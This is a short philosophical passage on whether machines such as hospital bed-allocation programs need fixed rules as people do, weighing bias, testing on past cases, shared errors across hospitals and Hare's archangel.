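Some of people's reasons for following rules don't apply to every machine. Juan's marriage might suffer if he kept calculating whether his wife deserved his attention, but a program that allocates hospital beds has no such relationship. A machine may still need a rule to protect it from bias. For example, the small language models that changed their probabilities when researchers added payoffs might do better with a fixed rule.

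Developers can also test a program on thousands of past cases before anyone relies on it, while a physician can't repeat her career with a different method. But if many hospitals use the program, they will all repeat any mistake the tests missed, whereas physicians with different habits would make different mistakes. A program also has no better record of effects over centuries than people have. Hare's archangel could do without rules because he had superhuman knowledge as well as speed, and a faster computer provides only speed.
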